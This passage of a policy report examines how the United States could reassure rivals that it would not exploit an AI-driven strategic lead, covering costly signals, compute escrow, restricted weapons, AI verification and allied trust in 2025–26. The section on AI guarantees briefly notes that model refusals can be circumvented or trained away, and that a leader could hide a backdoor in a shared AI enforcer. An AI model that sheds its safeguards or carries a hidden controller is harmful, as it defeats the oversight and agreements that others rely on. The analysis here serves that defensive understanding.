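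Hardly any of these limits protected the Soviet Union, which had its own army, a Security Council veto and eventually nuclear bombs. Trachtenberg argues that peace with Moscow came from an understanding in which each side respected the other's power and interests. The postwar institutions are therefore a useful precedent for promises to allies but a poor one for promises to China.

### What an AI lead adds

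In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would refrain from "trampling", which means using any decisive strategic advantage it gained from AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage will be possible, but a rival that expected one might still take preventive action. Reassuring rivals would therefore also protect the United States.

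One problem is the power shift problem, in which a promise has to bind a future country far stronger than the one that makes it. If the country behaves well while others can still punish it, that may reveal little about what it will do once they cannot. A sum of money that looks enormous now may also look trivial after years of AI-driven growth.

The type shift problem is that a country's intentions can change. Voters choose new leaders, and a cautious leader may become more ambitious once domination looks easy. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival compares what it would lose in a preventive war with what it would lose if it were later trampled, multiplied by the chance of that happening. If it would lose 20 in a war and 200 if trampled, it holds back only while it puts that chance at 10 per cent or less. Suppose a promise had to outlast three presidents, each with a 5 per cent chance of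 turning aggressive. Even if the president who made the promise was sincere, the chance that at least one of the three would turn aggressive would be about 14 per cent, which is above the rival's threshold.

### Four ways to signal restraint

A costly signal is an action that is more convincing than words because the sender pays for it. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Could it restrain a dominant leader? |
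|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Only if the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on a safeguard | Not by itself |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | Not by itself |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for good behaviour | A deposit held by another country | Only if the deposit exceeds the gain |

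Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive leader would accept larger ones than a restrained leader would. Suppose that a preventive war would do the leader 20 units of harm, and that domination would be worth 200 units to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would sacrifice up to 20 units to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would sacrifice up to 220, because avoiding the war would also preserve its chance to dominate. It can therefore copy any signal that a restrained leader would be willing to send. Instalment costs fail in the same way.

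Penalties and deposits can work because they change what the leader will want to do later. If breaking the promise meant losing more than 200, even an aggressive leader would keep it, and the rival would not need to know which kind of leader it faced. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be strong enough to punish the country themselves. Patell and Guest think that a ruined reputation would still hurt a dominant country, though probably too little to deter it.

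### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest propose several measures that need no new inventions. The United States could talk regularly with its rivals, which would at least give them fresh evidence about its intentions after each election. It could appoint military and political leaders known for caution about using force. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their models to behave.

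Congress could also make it harder for a president to attack alone. It could demand a say before any first strike (an attack designed to prevent retaliation), tighten the rules that let presidents delay telling it about covert action, and insist on fuller reports about secret weapons developed with AI.

Such laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill would have required consultation over combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might not have met that definition, since it could involve no soldiers and end in an hour. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that the weapons were nearly ready.

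Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. Most of these measures increase the political penalty for breaking a promise, so they would help most when the temptation to break it is moderate. In the opening example, they might raise the penalty from 20 to 40, which would still be far below 200.

### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

The more speculative proposals are meant to increase the penalty for breaking a promise or to make an attack impossible. Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would deposit something valuable with another country and lose it if it broke its promise. Computing power suits this well because American companies could use chips in a foreign data centre remotely while the promise held, and the host country could destroy the chips if the United States attacked. But a leader strong enough to overpower its rival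 might also seize the data centre, and nobody knows how large a deposit would be enough.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The leader would be tempted to feed them false signs of an attack, and its rival would be tempted to hide a real one. Simpler limits would be easier to trust. For example, a missile that disabled itself on entering Chinese airspace would only have to detect its own location. Even so, the United States would have to convert much of its arsenal and prove that it was not building unrestricted replacements.

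A third proposal would punish a first strike automatically, for example by cutting the power to important military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, which shows that an automatic penalty can still depend on governments to carry it out.

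### Could AI guarantee its owner's promises?

The leader could reassure other countries most strongly by removing its own option to attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Developers might build AI that lacked the abilities needed for trampling, or that had them but always refused to use them. Such a system's behavior would not change after an election, as a president's might.

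Nobody can yet make a model reliably refuse harmful requests. Users often find ways around safeguards, and anyone with a full copy of a model can cheaply train it to stop refusing. A harmless model might also invent something that people could turn into a weapon, or help to build a more dangerous successor. Banning all work that carries these risks would prevent much of the science that makes advanced AI worth having.

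Limits built into chips would be harder to remove. Researchers have proposed devices, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, that would let a chip run only approved kinds of work. These might take several years to develop, much longer than the present American lead over China.

A rival would also have to verify that the AI systems it knows about are as limited as the leader claims, and that the leader has no secret ones. AI inspectors could help check the known systems by testing them. Ruling out secret systems would require tracking computing power across the whole country, and AI could help inspectors analyse satellite images, electricity use and chip sales. But AI could not examine a site that nobody had found or that the leader would not open.

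Some people hope that rival countries could trust AI systems to hold weapons and enforce agreements between them. But the leader would probably know the most about how to build such a system, and might leave itself a hidden way to control it. The CIA and West German intelligence did something similar with Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments. They secretly owned the company from 1970 and read many of its customers' messages.

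The two countries could reduce this danger by designing the tools together, keeping them simple, and letting each side supply its own inspectors and hardware. They would have to do this early, because the further ahead the leader got, the less able its rival would be to find a trap in the leader's software. AI verification is therefore most promising between near equals. It is least reliable when one country is far ahead, which is also when the weaker country would need it most.

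### Why uncertainty makes restraint easier

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be very hard to prove to a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Proving it might still be possible with major technical breakthroughs and a great deal of political effort. They are more hopeful about a rival that doubts whether such an advantage is possible, or whether the United States would gain or abuse it.

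Suppose the rival from the earlier example, which attacks if it puts the danger above 10 per cent, sees a 30 per cent chance that the leader will gain the advantage and a 50 per cent chance that the leader would then abuse it. The overall danger is 15 per cent, so the rival attacks. If modest reassurance lowers the perceived chance of abuse to 30 per cent, the danger falls to 9 per cent and the rival holds back. If the leader were certain to gain the advantage, it would have to lower the perceived chance of abuse to 10 per cent. A rival that expected to catch up would need to trust the leader's promise only until it had done so.

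A leader that wants concessions would gain leverage by proving its lead, but doing so would also remove the doubt that makes its promises easier to accept.

### America's record

The United States has kept some important promises since 1945. It ended its occupations of Japan and West Germany, and it never used its atomic monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. The countries that relied on American protection instead of building nuclear weapons trusted the United States with their survival. *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (Gordon 2026) recalls that John F. Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, and counts only five new ones since his warning.

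Weaker adversaries have had less reason to trust American promises. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 American and other NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither country had a nuclear weapon, so Chinese leaders may conclude that their arsenal protects them better than an American promise.

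### The allies in 2025 and 2026

America's recent conduct toward its allies has made its promises less believable. Trump has threatened Greenland, which belongs to NATO ally Denmark, and vowed to withdraw troops from Europe (Henley, *Only one in 10 Europeans now see US as an ally*, 2026). In June 2026 Hegseth began a six-month review of American forces there (Scripps News, *Hegseth’s Brussels broadside*, 2026). NATO's top commander was already making backup plans for American cuts (ABC News, *NATO chief downplays US military cutbacks as top commander makes backup plans*, 2026).

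The European Council on Foreign Relations survey that Henley reports covered 15 countries. Only 11 per cent of respondents saw the United States as an ally, half the share recorded less than two years earlier, according to European Pravda's *Лише 11% європейців сприймають США як союзника* (2026). In Poland, 37 per cent expected America to defend their country if it were attacked, the highest share of the 15, compared with 20 per cent in Denmark and 12 per cent in Spain, according to B.T.'s *Undersøgelse* (2026).

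Governments do not always follow public opinion, and Europeans have not given up on the alliance. BSt Europe's *Unequal Trust, Shared Interests* (2026) finds that the United States is still the European Union's most valued ally, though its standing has fallen sharply since 2024. Taussig (2026), in *NATO 3.0*, argues that even a stronger Europe needs American leadership. But some allies are considering how to protect themselves without it. Gordon reports that more than 75 per cent of South Koreans now support having their own nuclear weapons, and that Poland's president has suggested that Poland should have them too.

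Chinese leaders could take this conduct as a sign that the United States is tired of defending other countries and may have little interest in ruling them. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that the AI age suits a United States with fewer military commitments. But it also notes the "overseas raids and threats of land grabs" of 2025, which suggest that an American government can want fewer obligations and still be willing to use force. Chinese leaders who saw the United States threaten an ally's territory would have little reason to expect better treatment for China.

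Gordon thinks allies would welcome a future president who renewed the old guarantees, but would know that the next election could lead to another reversal. This is Patell and Guest's type shift problem, and it already affects promises unrelated to AI. Congress can make some reversals harder. In December 2023 it barred presidents from withdrawing the United States from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. But no law can make a president want to defend an ally, and the treaty still lets each member decide how to respond to an attack.
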